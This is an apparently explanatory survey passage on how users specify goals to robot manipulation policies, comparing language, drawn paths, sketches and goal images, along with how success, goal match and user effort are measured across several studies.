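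Only the first explanation concerns I(X; S), the mutual information between the user's intent X and the specification S. The second concerns I(A; S | X), where A is a series of actions that would carry out the intent. This conditional mutual information measures how much the specification tells a robot about the actions when it already knows the intent. An increase in either quantity can raise the success rate.

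The route is part of X if the user cares about it. Otherwise, what the line shows about the route only helps the robot choose its actions. But the success rates in the table only measure whether the robot completed the task, so a robot that reached the goal by an unwanted route would score just as well.

Several details of the experiment suggest that guidance on how to move matters a great deal. Gu and colleagues show a scene in which the robot has to place an apple on a particular level of a stand. It fails with one drawn line but succeeds with a better one. The scene and goal are the same, so the better result must come from the better plan. Gu and colleagues also advise users who want an object placed high up to draw a path that rises above the target and then comes down.

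RT-Trajectory was also compared with a conventional program that moves the arm by converting gripper positions into joint angles, without learning. When a language model wrote the code that generated the path, this program completed 83% of picking trials and 71% of drawer-opening trials, while RT-Trajectory completed 89% and 60%. A precise path evidently provides most of the information needed for simple tasks like these.

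The conventional program did much worse with rough paths taken from videos of a person's hand. It completed 42% of picking trials and 25% of towel-folding trials, while RT-Trajectory completed at least 94% and 75%. RT-Trajectory's learned policy contributed to these results because it could correct a shaky path by looking at the scene. In one run, it failed to open a drawer by the handle, so it pulled on the drawer's edge, which the path had not shown. The comparison slightly favors the conventional program, which received full three-dimensional positions, whereas one version of RT-Trajectory received only a two-dimensional path.

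Gu and colleagues also chose their drawings in a way that favoured paths. For each test scene, they tried different drawings on a separately trained copy of RT-Trajectory with heights and kept the first one that worked. If none worked within the allowed attempts, they kept the last one. They do not describe a similar search for better wording. Each scene's goal image was the last frame of the run that supplied the drawing, so in scenes where every attempt failed, the goal-image policy may have received a picture of a failed result.

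The tasks were also not equally new in every format. Gu and colleagues compared the gripper's path in each test run with the paths in the training data using the Fréchet distance, the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk along one path and a dog along the other without either turning back. Many test paths were further from the nearest training path than training paths usually are from each other. But some runs that swivelled a chair closely resembled training runs that moved one object near another. The chair task was therefore only partly new for RT-Trajectory, while RT-1 had never received an instruction to push a chair.

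Gu and colleagues see the main advantage of their format as the fact that a new task often looks like an old one when drawn as a path, even if its description shares no verb with the training data. Drawn paths also help the robot with the movement, so they are a good choice if the aim is to complete tasks. But this is a weaker reason to think that a sentence leaves the user's wishes unclear, since any person who heard "fold the towel from the bottom right" would know roughly what to do.

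### A line against a sentence in one model

A later experiment in *MolmoAct* gives partial credit, which makes it easier to tell whether the input conveyed the goal. The scene held a clean bowl and a dirty bowl. The experimenters first gave an ambiguous instruction such as "pick up the bowl" and let the model predict a path towards one of them. They then tried to redirect it to the other bowl, either with a line through up to five points on the camera image or with a new sentence. Ten people supplied the sentences. A policy that ignored the new input would have continued towards the wrong bowl, so the experiment tests whether the input changes the behaviour.

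Each method had 15 trials. The robot scored 0.5 for moving towards the right bowl, 0.85 for grasping it and 1 for lifting it. *MolmoAct* reports a success rate of 75% for the drawn line, but this is the average score. The trial records show how far the robot got:

| Policy and input | Moved towards the right bowl | Grasped it | Lifted it | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct, drawn line | 14 of 15 | 9 | 7 | 0.75 |
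| MolmoAct, new sentence | 9 of 15 | 4 | 2 | 0.41 |
| π0-FAST, new sentence | 4 of 15 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |

The first column of results comes closest to measuring whether the user's choice of bowl reached the policy. The robot set off in the right direction in 14 trials with a line and 9 with a sentence. It went on to lift the bowl in 7 of those 14 trials with a line, and in 2 of the 9 with a sentence. The line may therefore have helped with the approach and the grasp as well as the choice of bowl, but there were too few trials to be sure.

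Unfamiliar wording also affects this result. The sentences paired with this task's demonstrations called the bowls "clean" and "dirty", and the experimenters deliberately tested other wordings. Only two sentences earned full marks, and both contained the word "dirty". "Pick up the orange bowl" and "pick up the bowl on the left" scored zero.

The model had more training with drawn lines. Its general training included 10.5 million examples with a path drawn on the image. For the bowl task, half of the demonstrations took unusual routes to the same bowl so that the model would learn how lines relate to movements.

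The experiment therefore shows that this model follows a new line more reliably than a new phrase. It doesn't show how the line compares with a sentence in wording the model learned in training. But users don't know which words were in the training data, so the model's failure with ordinary paraphrases is a practical problem, even if "the bowl on the left" is clear to a person.

### Pictures made from the user's own sentence

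Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 with generated pictures rather than a photograph of the finished scene. A separate image model takes the current camera view and the instruction for the next step, and generates pictures of how the scene should look when that step is complete. It generates new pictures whenever the instruction changes or four seconds have passed. π0.7 then acts on the instruction and the pictures together. In the comparison run, it receives the instruction without the pictures.

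The results varied by task, and Ai and colleagues present most of them as charts without exact numbers. On short new tasks, such as scooping rice into a cooker or wiping a pair of headphones, the two versions did about equally well. The pictures helped when an instruction was harder to interpret, such as a request for the object one would use to eat soup. They also helped when a person talked the robot through a longer task step by step, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer.

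Pictures helped most when the task went against the training data, which included many examples of food moving from the fridge to the microwave but none of it going the other way. When Ai and colleagues asked the robot to do the reverse, the pictures were critical for success. The instruction must have specified the goal, because the image model turned the same words into useful pictures. The policy could act on that goal from a picture but had trouble doing so from text.

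The pictures also helped π0.7 fold laundry with a pair of large industrial arms, for which it had no folding data. It had learned to fold with smaller arms that hold cloth at a different angle. With the generated pictures, it succeeded in folding a shirt in 80% of trials. Ten experienced human operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded in 80.6% of their 30 attempts. The pictures showed suitable grasps for the new arms but added no information about what the user wanted, which was still a folded shirt.

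A picture of the near future also nearly determines how the robot should move. Ai and colleagues found that the model learned much faster with such pictures, because predicting an action became little more than working out which movement leads from the current frame to the next one. They included the pictures in only a quarter of the training examples. A user could realistically supply only a photograph of the finished table, which leaves many more movements possible. The π0.7 results therefore don't show how well a user's own goal image would work.

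The same model's prompt also includes labels for speed, quality and mistakes. They are part of the specification and raise success, but they don't help the robot tell one user's goal from another's. In use, Ai and colleagues always ask for the highest quality and no mistakes. A version trained without the labels completed fewer tasks, and the difference was even larger in tasks completed per hour. The labels let the model learn from poor recordings without imitating them.

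### The current ranking

Chen, Bhatia and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison, using a policy that accepts several kinds of text command. A command can name the whole task, name a smaller step, describe a motion such as "move left", give an object's pixel position or list the pixels the gripper should pass through. In one experiment, a person watched a real robot arm and issued new commands as needed, at least two seconds apart. The person could use any kind of command in some trials and only one kind in others.

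The robot completed nearly every task when the person could choose freely among the kinds of command. Each kind used alone did better than a sentence naming the whole task, but none was best for every type of task. Motion commands were the best single kind overall, and they worked best when the task depended on spatial relations such as left and right. Pixel positions and gripper paths worked best with objects whose names the policy had never learned. Commands that named a task or a step were reliable for familiar actions but were never the best.

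The success of motion commands is surprising, since "move left" conveys very little about what the user wants. The policy used the scene to work out the rest. An empty gripper told to move left would usually move left and down towards an object, while a gripper already holding something might move towards a container. This worked less well when there were two objects on the left, but the person could correct the robot with another command. The result therefore also depended on someone who knew the goal and watched every step. It shows that the arm was physically capable of the tasks, but doesn't measure how much a single command conveys.

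Chen, Bhatia and colleagues repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 3.0 in the person's place, on a new set of mostly longer tasks. The robot completed 64% of the scored stages on average when Gemini could only name steps, and 84% when Gemini could also use motions and pixel positions. Gemini's instructions and its record of earlier attempts were otherwise the same. The researchers left out gripper paths because Gemini was poor at producing them.

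In one failure, naming the step precisely was not enough because the policy could not recognize a screw. Gemini told the robot to grasp a screw, but the robot picked up a corn cob. Gemini had it drop the corn and repeated the instruction, and the robot picked up the corn again. On later attempts it took a mushroom.

The 2023 order of path, picture and sentence therefore no longer works as a general ranking. A position or a path is a good choice for an object the policy can't recognise by name, and a picture of the next step can help with an unfamiliar robot. On short, simple tasks, π0.7 does about as well with language alone. None of these comparisons tests a goal sketch or a complete demonstration as the goal, and Sundaresan and colleagues compared sketches with other formats mainly by looking at the finished scene.

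In the newest systems, what the user provides can also differ from what the policy receives. In another experiment by Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, the user gave one ordinary sentence, and a second model translated it into motions, positions and paths for the policy. This system's success rate across 12 groups of tasks was 84.6%, compared with 50.5% for a standard policy that read the sentence directly. Both systems had the same underlying design and had learned from the same robot demonstrations. A gap of 34 percentage points, about as wide as the one between drawn lines and new sentences in the bowl experiment, can therefore arise even when the user conveys the same information.

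## Does the finished scene match the user's goal?

A success rate counts every completed trial the same. Suppose a user wants the mug on a particular spot, but the experimenter asked only for a mug next to the notebook. If the robot leaves the mug ten centimetres from that spot, the experimenter will still record a success. Success rates can also hide other faults. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), human annotators classified many successful runs by the VLA π0 as low-quality. Goal images, goal sketches and sentences specify the end state with different precision, so comparing them requires measuring how close the finished scene is to the one the user wanted.

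Sundaresan and colleagues made the first close comparison of these three formats using measures of this kind.

### One arrangement, stated three ways

Three policies were trained on the same set of about 80,000 recorded runs. RT-1 takes a sentence as its goal, RT-Goal-Image takes the last frame of a run, and RT-Sketch takes a drawing of that frame. The two visual policies share a network design and stack the goal picture with the recent camera frames. RT-1 has an extra part for processing text but is otherwise the same.

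The network that made these drawings first learned from 1,000 internet pictures, each outlined by five people. Because a scene has many valid drawings, training penalised only the distance between the network's drawing and the closest of the five outlines. The researchers then tuned the network on their own sketches, which left out the robot's arm.

The tests covered six skills: moving one object near another, taking an object out of a drawer, opening a drawer, closing a drawer, knocking an object over and standing one upright. Each skill had 15 scenarios. For each one, the researchers photographed the starting scene, moved the objects by hand to where they should end up, and photographed the result. They also wrote an instruction, and one person drew the sketches. Before each trial, an operator lined up the real objects with the starting photograph.

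Sundaresan and colleagues measured the match by pixel error and by human ratings. Pixel error is the distance between the centre of the moved object in the robot's result and its centre in the goal photograph, both marked by an annotator. For the ratings, 62 people with no knowledge of the system watched videos of the runs and scored two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One was about whether the robot did what the goal asked (semantic alignment), and raters saw the task sentence beside the video. The other was about whether the objects ended up where they should (spatial alignment), and raters saw a visual goal. Between 8 and 12 people rated each skill. According to a later version of the paper, the raters didn't know which policy they were watching.

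The researchers also counted excessive retrying, where a robot keeps grasping and putting down objects to match the goal more closely and ends up knocking something off the table or undoing its own progress.

| Test (15 trials per policy) | Pixel error: language | Pixel error: sketch | Pixel error: goal image | Excessive retrying: language | Excessive retrying: sketch | Excessive retrying: goal image |
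|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move near | 5.43 | 3.49 | 3.89 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Take from drawer | 5.69 | 4.77 | 4.74 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Open drawer | 4.51 | 3.34 | 4.98 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Close drawer | 2.69 | 3.02 | 3.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Knock over | 7.39 | 5.36 | 5.63 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Stand upright | 7.84 | 5.08 | 4.18 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Move near, with distractors | – | 4.78 | 7.95 | – | 2 | 10 |
| Ambiguous language | 8.03 | 4.45 | – | 6 | 2 | – |

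The formats performed comparably on the six plain skills. Sketches had the lowest error on three skills, goal images on two and language on one, and several of the gaps were less than a pixel. All three policies had average ratings between "agree" and "strongly agree" for nearly every skill. In the later version, tests detected no difference between sketches and the other formats on five skills for semantic alignment and on four for spatial alignment. These results don't show that the formats are equal, because tests on 15 scenes could easily miss a modest difference.

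The formats differ more clearly in excessive retrying, which happened across the six skills in 20 of 90 trials with goal images, 5 with sketches and 1 with language. Sundaresan and colleagues think the goal-image policy attends too closely to individual pixels. If they are right, this is a practical drawback of overspecification, because the photograph fixes every position exactly and the robot always has something left to correct.

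### Extra objects and unclear sentences

The largest differences come from two harder tests. In one, the researchers repeated the 15 move-near scenes with five to nine extra objects on the table. The error rose from 3.49 to 4.78 pixels with sketches, and from 3.89 to 7.95 pixels with goal images. Raters scored the sketch runs 1.5 times as high as the goal-image runs for semantic alignment and 1.63 times as high for spatial alignment. The goal-image policy often picked up the wrong object, put it down and picked it up again. In one trial it picked up a blue drinks can instead of a blue bag of chips.

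The operator added the extra objects after lining up the scene, and the goal photographs came from the existing catalogue, so they presumably showed a table without those objects. A user who photographed the cluttered table would have supplied a better picture. The result is therefore mainly about outdated goal images.

RT-Sketch was also trained on more varied goals: a random mixture of line drawings, coloured drawings, photographs reduced to their edges, and ordinary goal photographs. RT-Goal-Image was trained only on the ordinary photographs. Training on such a mixture could by itself teach a policy to ignore incidental detail. Testing RT-Sketch with goal photographs in the cluttered scenes would have separated the effect of the training from the effect of the drawing, but the paper reports no such test.

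The other hard test used 15 scenes with problematic instructions. Sketches had an error of 4.45 pixels and language 8.03, and the ratings were 2.39 times higher for sketches on semantic alignment and 2.79 times higher on spatial alignment. The instructions had three different problems, however:

- "Move apple near orange", on a table with several oranges, really does leave the choice open.
- "Move left apple near orange" is clear to any person, but RT-1's training contained no such directions.
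- "Complete the rainbow" needs an abstract idea that RT-1 had never met.

Only in the oranges task does a sentence convey less than a drawing. The other two tasks mostly test RT-1's vocabulary, and the averages combine all three. RT-1 often picked up an object mentioned in the sentence but made no further progress. When asked to move a bag of chips to a pile on the left, it tried to open a drawer.

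The semantic ratings support this reading. Raters judged semantic alignment against the sentence, and an apple next to the wrong orange still satisfies "move apple near orange". If RT-1's main fault had been choosing the wrong orange, its semantic ratings should have been fairly high. They were low, which suggests that RT-1 often failed to do what the sentence said under any interpretation.

### A low error with the can on its side

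The task of standing a can upright exposes a flaw in pixel error as a measure of success. The centre of a can is in nearly the same place whether the can is standing or lying, so leaving it on its side barely affects the error. RT-Sketch and RT-Goal-Image usually moved the can to the right place but left it on its side. RT-1, the language policy, usually stood it up, but in the wrong place. RT-1 had the highest pixel error (7.84), compared with 5.08 for RT-Sketch and 4.18 for RT-Goal-Image, even though it was the only policy that usually stood the can up.

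The semantic ratings did reflect the failure. In the later version, Sundaresan and colleagues suggest that a drawing may not make the desired orientation clear enough. That can't be the whole explanation, because the goal-image policy also left cans lying down, even though its photograph showed the can standing. They also trained a policy that takes both a sketch and a sentence, which turned objects upright better than the sketch policy did and placed them more accurately than the language policy did.

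Measuring pose, which includes orientation as well as position, would have revealed the problem without raters. *Metric-VLA* (2026) counts a run as a success only if the object's final pose meets the geometric constraints in the instruction. Its simulated test set has 540 tasks, half of them with metric goals. Exact poses are available in simulation, but on a real table they have to be estimated.

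The pixel error also doesn't reflect what happens after the robot comes closest to the goal, because the annotator marked the frame that best matched the goal rather than the last frame of the video. A robot that puts the chips in the right place and then pushes them away still gets a low error. Excessive retrying does this kind of damage, so the errors for goal images probably understate how far the final scenes were from the goal.

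The annotator also marked only the object that had moved. In one cluttered scene, RT-Sketch carried a green can to a red one, as the sketch showed, but knocked the red can over, which the green can's position does not reflect. The same pixel error can also mean different distances on the table, since a centimetre covers fewer pixels further from the camera.

### What a rating 2.79 times higher means

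A ratio of ratings depends on where the scale starts. Suppose one policy averages 2 on a 1-to-7 scale and another averages 5, so the second scores 2.5 times as high. If the raters had chosen the same options for the same robot behavior, but the options were numbered from 0 to 6, the averages would be 1 and 4, and the ratio would be 4.

The published ratios still limit how high the language scores could have been, because no average can exceed 7. If sketches scored 2.79 times as high as language on spatial alignment, language averaged at most 7/2.79, or about 2.5. For semantic alignment the limit is 7/2.39, or about 2.9. Both are well below the midpoint of 4, so on the whole raters disagreed that RT-1 had reached the goal. The slightly lower ratios in the later version, 2.71 and 2.33, lead to the same conclusion.

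That version also applies the Mann-Whitney test, which suits ratings better because it uses only their order. The test compares every sketch rating with every goal-image rating and counts how often the sketch rating is higher. For spatial alignment in the cluttered scenes, the count was 22,233 and the p-value about 3 in a trillion. A count that large requires at least 299 ratings, but the robot made only 30 runs in that experiment. The test therefore treats several people's ratings of the same run as independent, though they are not separate trials of the robot. The p-value is good evidence that raters preferred these sketch runs, but much weaker evidence about what would happen in 15 new scenes.

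The raters may also have applied different standards to different formats. The visual goal beside the video could be the goal photograph or a sketch. If RT-Sketch's raters saw the sketch, they were comparing the scene with a less detailed goal than raters who saw a photograph, which would make a match easier to achieve.

The raters judged whether a scene matched a goal that the experimenters had set, rather than a goal of the raters' own, and the later version states that this was not a user study. Such ratings can show that a robot followed a drawing, but only the person who made the drawing could have judged whether it captured what they had in mind.

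### Sketches traced from the answer

Most of the sketches in these results were line sketches, which the artist traced over the goal photograph, so they have the same perspective and exact positions as the photograph. A user who already had that photograph could give it to the robot instead of a sketch.

The researchers point out that users could instead trace over the robot's current camera view. This would help with the table edge, the drawers and anything else that stays put. But the object that has to move is still in its old place in that view, so users would have to draw it at its new position by eye, and the pixel error measures that part of the drawing.

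A smaller experiment compared traced sketches with free-hand ones, for which the artist looked at the photograph but drew on a blank canvas. It used five trials per skill. Sundaresan and colleagues report these pixel errors for RT-Sketch:

| Skill | Free-hand sketch | Traced lines | Traced lines with colour | Edges extracted from the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move near | 7.21 | 3.49 | 3.45 | 3.36 |
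| Open drawer | 3.75 | 3.34 | 2.48 | 2.13 |

The paper's description of free-hand sketches as not far behind the others is fair for the drawer, which can only slide in and out. On the move-near task, however, their error was about twice that of traced sketches, and higher than the 5.43 pixels RT-1 achieved on the same skill from a sentence. The comparison with RT-1 is rough because the free-hand figure comes from five trials and RT-1's from fifteen. The figures for traced sketches are also identical to those in the main experiment, so the columns may not cover the same scenes. Even so, the main advantage of a sketch over a sentence is supposed to be spatial precision, and these figures don't show that advantage for free-hand sketches.

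The ratings follow the same pattern. Free-hand sketches averaged around 4 and traced ones nearly 7. In one free-hand trial, the sketch's altered perspective and scale led the robot to the wrong drawer.

The researchers checked whether the policy depended on one artist's style. Six other people made 30 sketches of five move-near goals, and 22 raters saw no clear drop in spatial alignment. But these people traced the goal photographs too. The result shows that the policy tolerates different line styles, but not how well it handles sketches drawn on a blank page, where people differ in how accurately they place objects.

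### The disagreement over scene images

Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) had earlier ranked the formats differently. In *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, they found that images of the robot's own scene specified goals better than drawings did. They tested whether general image networks could recognise a finished task from a goal the networks had never seen before, and used no policy that had learned from sketches.

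The method compares changes. A network ψ turns each picture into a list of numbers. The user supplies a picture G₀ of, say, a closed microwave and a picture G₁ of an open one, and the robot has a picture X₀ of its scene at the start and Xₜ at a later moment. The score is

cos(ψ(Xₜ) − ψ(X₀), ψ(G₁) − ψ(G₀)),

which is high when the robot's scene has changed in the same direction as the user's pair of pictures. Cui and colleagues ranked recorded frames from a simulated kitchen by this score and calculated the share of the top 25 that showed the finished task.

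With CLIP, a network trained on internet images and their captions, the share was 90.8% for images of the same scene, 60.7% for internet photographs, 41.9% for drawings and 9.8% for text. Picking frames at random would give 11.4%. The share for drawings varied widely, from 98% for one cabinet door to 0% for another. When the pool mixed frames from all the tasks, the formats ranked in the same order, but the shares fell to 77.3% for same-scene images and 16.7% for drawings.

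Much of the 49-percentage-point gap between same-scene images and drawings has little to do with drawing, because internet photographs of other kitchens already score 30 points lower than same-scene images. Comparing those photographs with drawings is closer to a test of the medium, and that gap is 19 points. Text scores below chance because this method handles sentences badly. A person could easily pick out frames of an open microwave from the words "open the microwave".

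Sundaresan and colleagues reply that Cui and colleagues reached their conclusion because they did not train a policy on sketches. They call their own result different and complementary, and cite the higher ratings for sketches in the cluttered scenes. The reply is reasonable, and the two findings are compatible, because a network will probably interpret goal sketches badly without training on them but can interpret them about as well as photographs after training on 80,000 examples. Outside the cluttered scenes, RT-Sketch doesn't show that sketches are better than photographs.

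The tasks also hardly overlap. Cui and colleagues say that their method doesn't suit goals defined by location. It can recognise an open door, but moving a can to a particular place on a counter, where a sketch should be most useful, is outside its scope.

### Can a model judge the match?

The score of Cui and colleagues measures goal match automatically. A policy trained with it as a reward reached 90.8% of expert performance, compared with 80.7% for plain imitation. However, the score was sensitive to the robot's arm blocking the view. Sundaresan and colleagues considered similarity scores of this kind too brittle for evaluation and used human raters instead, which took more than eight hours for 400 robot runs.

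Since 2025, many researchers have used vision-language models to judge from video whether the robot succeeded. *OSCAR* (2026) tested one such model on 100 real robot clips that humans had labelled, half of them successes. The model matched the human label on 45 of the 50 failures but only 33 of the 50 successes, or 78 clips in total.

Errors of this size make the difference between policies look smaller. If a policy's true success rate is s, the judge's measured rate will average 0.66s + 0.10(1 − s). True rates of 80% and 50% would come out as 55% and 38%, so a gap of 30 percentage points would shrink to 17. The ranking would stay the same as long as the judge has the same error rates for every format, but it could change if the judge missed successes more often in, say, runs with a lot of retrying.

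Judges can do much better on familiar robots. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained an open model on about 52,600 recorded episodes. It reached 95.2% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) on new episodes from the same model of robot. On robots and laboratories it had not seen, its probability of scoring a random success above a random failure was 0.890, slightly below the 0.900 it had before the extra training. The training taught it to judge one kind of robot but apparently did not help it judge others.

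Grading partial success is harder than judging whether a task succeeded or failed. *RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 models on five-point scores. The best, which was trained for this task, was off by 0.67 points on average, and GPT-5 mini by 0.69. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model with robot training, was off by 0.91 and came eleventh. The general models in that test are now more than a year old, so current ones may well be better. *Robo2Process* (2026) found that, among 11 open models, those that better understood the steps of a manipulation task also tended to give more accurate scores. But on one part of the benchmark, extra training on such steps reduced a smaller model's error from 1.09 to 1.05 and raised a larger one's from 1.00 to 1.02.

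The judge's instructions affect which results it accepts. *WorldGym* (2025) told GPT-4o to disregard the identity of objects where necessary, because its videos were too blurred to show them clearly. If the task was to put a certain object in a basket, any object in the basket would count. A judge with these instructions would pass one of RT-Sketch's clearest failures, in which the robot moved an apple instead of a bag of chips. *WorldGym* also found that GPT-4o was much more accurate when given the whole video than when given only the first and last frames.

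To compare goal formats, the judge also needs to know what the user meant. A model given only "move apple near orange" can't determine which orange the user meant, so it would give a language policy a full score for guessing. *WorldArena* (2026) avoids this by showing its judge a reference run and telling it to fail any run whose final frames differ significantly. However, this may fail a different arrangement that the user would have liked just as much. In *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2026), the judge sees the starting image, the goal image, the instruction and up to 24 frames, many of them from the end of the video. It uses the same scoring guide as the human raters and also lowers the score if the goal suddenly appears in the last frames, a fault found particularly in generated videos.

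Splitting the goal into small checks can help a model judge agree with people. *WorldExam* (2026) did this for generated videos, using 5,793 yes-or-no items on 800 videos, with three human annotators per item. The correlation between model and human scores was 0.90 for goal completion but only 0.70 for social interaction. A high correlation means the model and people rank videos similarly, though the model may still be consistently more lenient. For the mug task, a checklist could ask separately about the mug's position, its orientation and the laptop's position. This would catch a mug left lying on its side, which the pixel error would miss.

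Some studies use one model to check another. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) had three models rate the same robot videos and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It kept two of the models and used their consensus, because even those two agreed only moderately. A consensus removes some mistakes that only one model makes, but if both models overlook a can on its side, they will agree and the mistake will remain.

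## How much time and effort does each format cost the user?

The most accurate sketches in Sundaresan and colleagues' tests were traced from a photograph of the finished scene, which someone first had to arrange by hand. Pixel error doesn't measure this extra work. In the mug task, a user who makes a goal image this way has already put the mug on its spot and no longer needs the robot. Taking the photograph is worthwhile only if the robot will have to restore the same scene many times.

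Other formats take time and effort too. A user has to learn to steer an arm with a joystick, for example, or redo a drawing that the robot misread. Researchers measure this by timing people and asking them how hard the work was.

### Stopwatches and questionnaires

Specification time is how long a user takes to produce a specification, but researchers start and stop the clock at different points, so times from different studies are hard to compare. *AnyUser* (2026), which tested a system that takes instructions drawn on a camera picture, timed users from when they saw the task until they confirmed their instruction. The averages for four groups of users ranged from 49.8 to 68.3 seconds. *Sketch Interface for Teleoperation of Mobile Manipulator* (2025) kept timing until the robot had lifted the object, but excluded time spent rescuing the robot after an error. *How Should We Teach Robots?*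 (2026) timed only the demonstration. It let people repeat about 3% of the demonstrations and discarded the earlier attempts.

The usual measure of effort is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. Each scale normally runs from 0 to 100, and higher always means more workload, so a perfect performance scores 0. In the full version, people also go through all 15 pairs of scales and choose the one in each pair that added more to their workload. The number of times they choose scale i is its weight wᵢ. If rᵢ is the rating on that scale, the overall score is

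Σ wᵢ rᵢ / 15.

A simpler version, Raw TLX, is the average of the six ratings. Suppose someone guides an arm through the mug task by hand and rates physical demand at 70, effort at 50 and the other four scales at 20. The Raw TLX score is 33. If physical demand has a weight of 5 and effort a weight of 4, the weighted score is 45.

Either total can hide that a format reduces one kind of effort but increases another. In *DexDirect* (2026), operators who guided a robot arm by hand had an average Raw TLX workload score of 2.01 on an adapted scale, compared with 3.08 and 3.81 for two remote-control systems, but their physical demand was higher, at 3.23 compared with 2.72 and 2.62. In *Interactive Robot Programming for Surface Finishing via Task-Centric Mixed Reality Interfaces* (2025), marking contact points through a headset was less physically demanding than guiding the robot to them, but visual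 feedback in the headset seemed to add mental workload.

*Just Like This* (2026) compared speech alone, speech with pointing, and a system that also accepts demonstrations by hand. Of the six scales, only physical demand differed reliably. The study concerned computer graphics, but the same difference could appear with robots. A user with weak arms and a user who finds joysticks confusing could rank the same two formats in opposite orders, so an average of their ratings would not describe either user.

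The questionnaire can also miss differences when the task is easy. Merker and colleagues found generally low workload among people who guided a robot arm by hand, and suggest the lack of time pressure as the reason. If two formats score equally in a quiet laboratory, one might still be more tiring for someone cooking dinner.

The System Usability Scale (SUS) measures how usable people find a system as a whole. They rate their agreement with five favourable and five unfavourable statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Each favourable statement contributes its rating minus 1, and each unfavourable one contributes 5 minus its rating. Multiplying the sum by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100, and someone who answers 3 throughout gives the system a 50. A poor microphone or a crowded screen also lowers the score, so SUS doesn't measure the goal format alone.

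Some researchers also ask users how confident they are that the robot will understand them. Of all these measures, this comes closest to measuring whether the specification conveyed what the user wanted. However, users can be confident about an instruction that the robot then misinterprets.

### Editing pictures and typing steps

A user can edit a picture of the scene instead of rearranging the real one. *ImageInThat* (Mahadevan, Mutlu and colleagues, 2025) describes an editor in which the user drags objects to new places and clicks a cupboard to open it. Moving another object or opening a cupboard adds a picture to a timeline, so the finished instruction is a series of goal images.

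Ten people used the editor and a typed alternative to give instructions for four tasks in simulated kitchens: storing groceries, sorting fruit, cooking a stir-fry and washing dishes. Parts of these tasks are awkward to describe, such as placing an onion to the left of a big potato or picking out one of several apples. In the typed version, people filled the same timeline with written steps, each about a single object. The researchers removed the editor's usual language features, such as automatic captions, for the comparison.

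| Average | Edited pictures | Typed steps |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 110.8 s | 363.9 s |
| All errors per task | 2.26 | 2.55 |
| Missing steps per task | 1.26 | 2.00 |
| Confidence that the robot would understand (1–7) | 6.42 | 4.71 |
| SUS score (0–100) | 87.8 | 61.8 |

People also reported lower workload with the pictures. Comparing the two average times gives a saving of about 70%, but Mahadevan and colleagues report 64.8%, possibly because they averaged the percentage saved on each task.

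Participants seem to have spent much of their typing time removing ambiguity. They wrote complicated phrases to tell similar objects apart, and they had to remember where everything was after each step. One compared it to "playing a game of blindfolded chess". With pictures, they could see the current arrangement and drag the object they meant.

To count errors, two experimenters wrote an ideal list of steps for each task and looked for steps that were missing, unnecessary or needlessly split in two. Missing steps matter most here because they leave the task underspecified, while an unnecessary step may only waste the robot's time. The total number of errors didn't differ significantly between the methods, but people left out fewer steps with pictures. The breakdown may be unreliable, because the three published categories for pictures add up to 1.84 errors, but the stated total is 2.26.

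The statistical tests also overstate the evidence. They treat 38 pairs of tasks as independent (the researchers lost two of the 40 to data corruption), but the pairs came from only ten people, and someone who types slowly will do so in every task. In the worst case, all of one person's tasks carry no more information than a single task. Each t statistic then shrinks by a factor of √(38/10), or about 1.95. For time, it falls from 8.96 to 4.6, still far above the 2.26 required for significance at the 5% level with ten people. For missing steps, it falls from 2.43 to 1.25. The time saving is therefore convincing for these tasks, but the difference in missing steps could be chance.

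Mahadevan and colleagues describe their text condition as the worst case for language and their image condition as the best case for pictures. People had to type, although many would rather speak, and they had to spell out every step, although a language model could have split "wash the dishes" into steps for them. Xu and Wu's participants could describe a task however they liked, and they used only about 16 words for the longest tasks, which takes less than ten seconds to say. But those instructions were incomplete, so the time it takes to give an instruction in language depends heavily on how much the user leaves the robot to work out.

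The measured times also exclude preparation. Before a user can drag a mug, the program has to find the objects, cut them out of the picture and fill in the background behind them, which can take minutes. For a real kitchen, someone also has to photograph the cupboards and drawers both open and closed. If preparation takes a user ten minutes, the saving of 253 seconds per task makes up for it during the third task, so typing would be quicker for a user with only one task.

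No robot carried out the participants' instructions during the study, so the times measure how quickly people could produce a specification that satisfied them and can't be compared with task success. The researchers separately tested turning edited pictures into robot code.

### Many drawings and many demonstrations

Small differences in specification time add up when a robot needs dozens of examples to learn a task. Mehta and colleagues built L2D2 so that users could supply most of those examples as drawings.

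The system starts with one photograph of the arm and table. The user types the names of the relevant objects, and the system cuts them out of the photograph, moves them to random positions and fills in the gaps. This gives every example a new picture without anyone touching the table. On each picture, the user draws the gripper's path and marks where it should turn, open or close. The system converts the drawings into movements in space and trains a policy on them.

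The user then gives a few physical demonstrations. The program uses these first to improve its conversion from pixels to positions and then to train the policy further. It trains on the drawings before the physical demonstrations because there are more drawings, and they would outweigh the demonstrations in a single mixed set.

Twelve people who had never used such drawing interfaces taught a robot to drop a block into a bin and to scoop from a bowl. They tried four methods, with five minutes of practice on each:

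- remote control with a joystick, with five demonstrations per task
- a version of RT-Trajectory, with five drawings per task and heights for the main points
- S2S, which needs each path drawn from two camera views, with ten drawings per task
- L2D2, with four drawings and one physical demonstration per task

L2D2 took significantly less time than any other method. People made about 20 drawings in the time it took to give 10 physical demonstrations. L2D2 as a whole took less than 75% as long as remote control and saved 20 minutes per 100 demonstrations. If a drawing takes half as long as a physical demonstration, four drawings and one demonstration take 60% as long as five demonstrations. Saving 20 minutes per 100 would then mean that each physical demonstration takes roughly 30 seconds and each drawing roughly 15.

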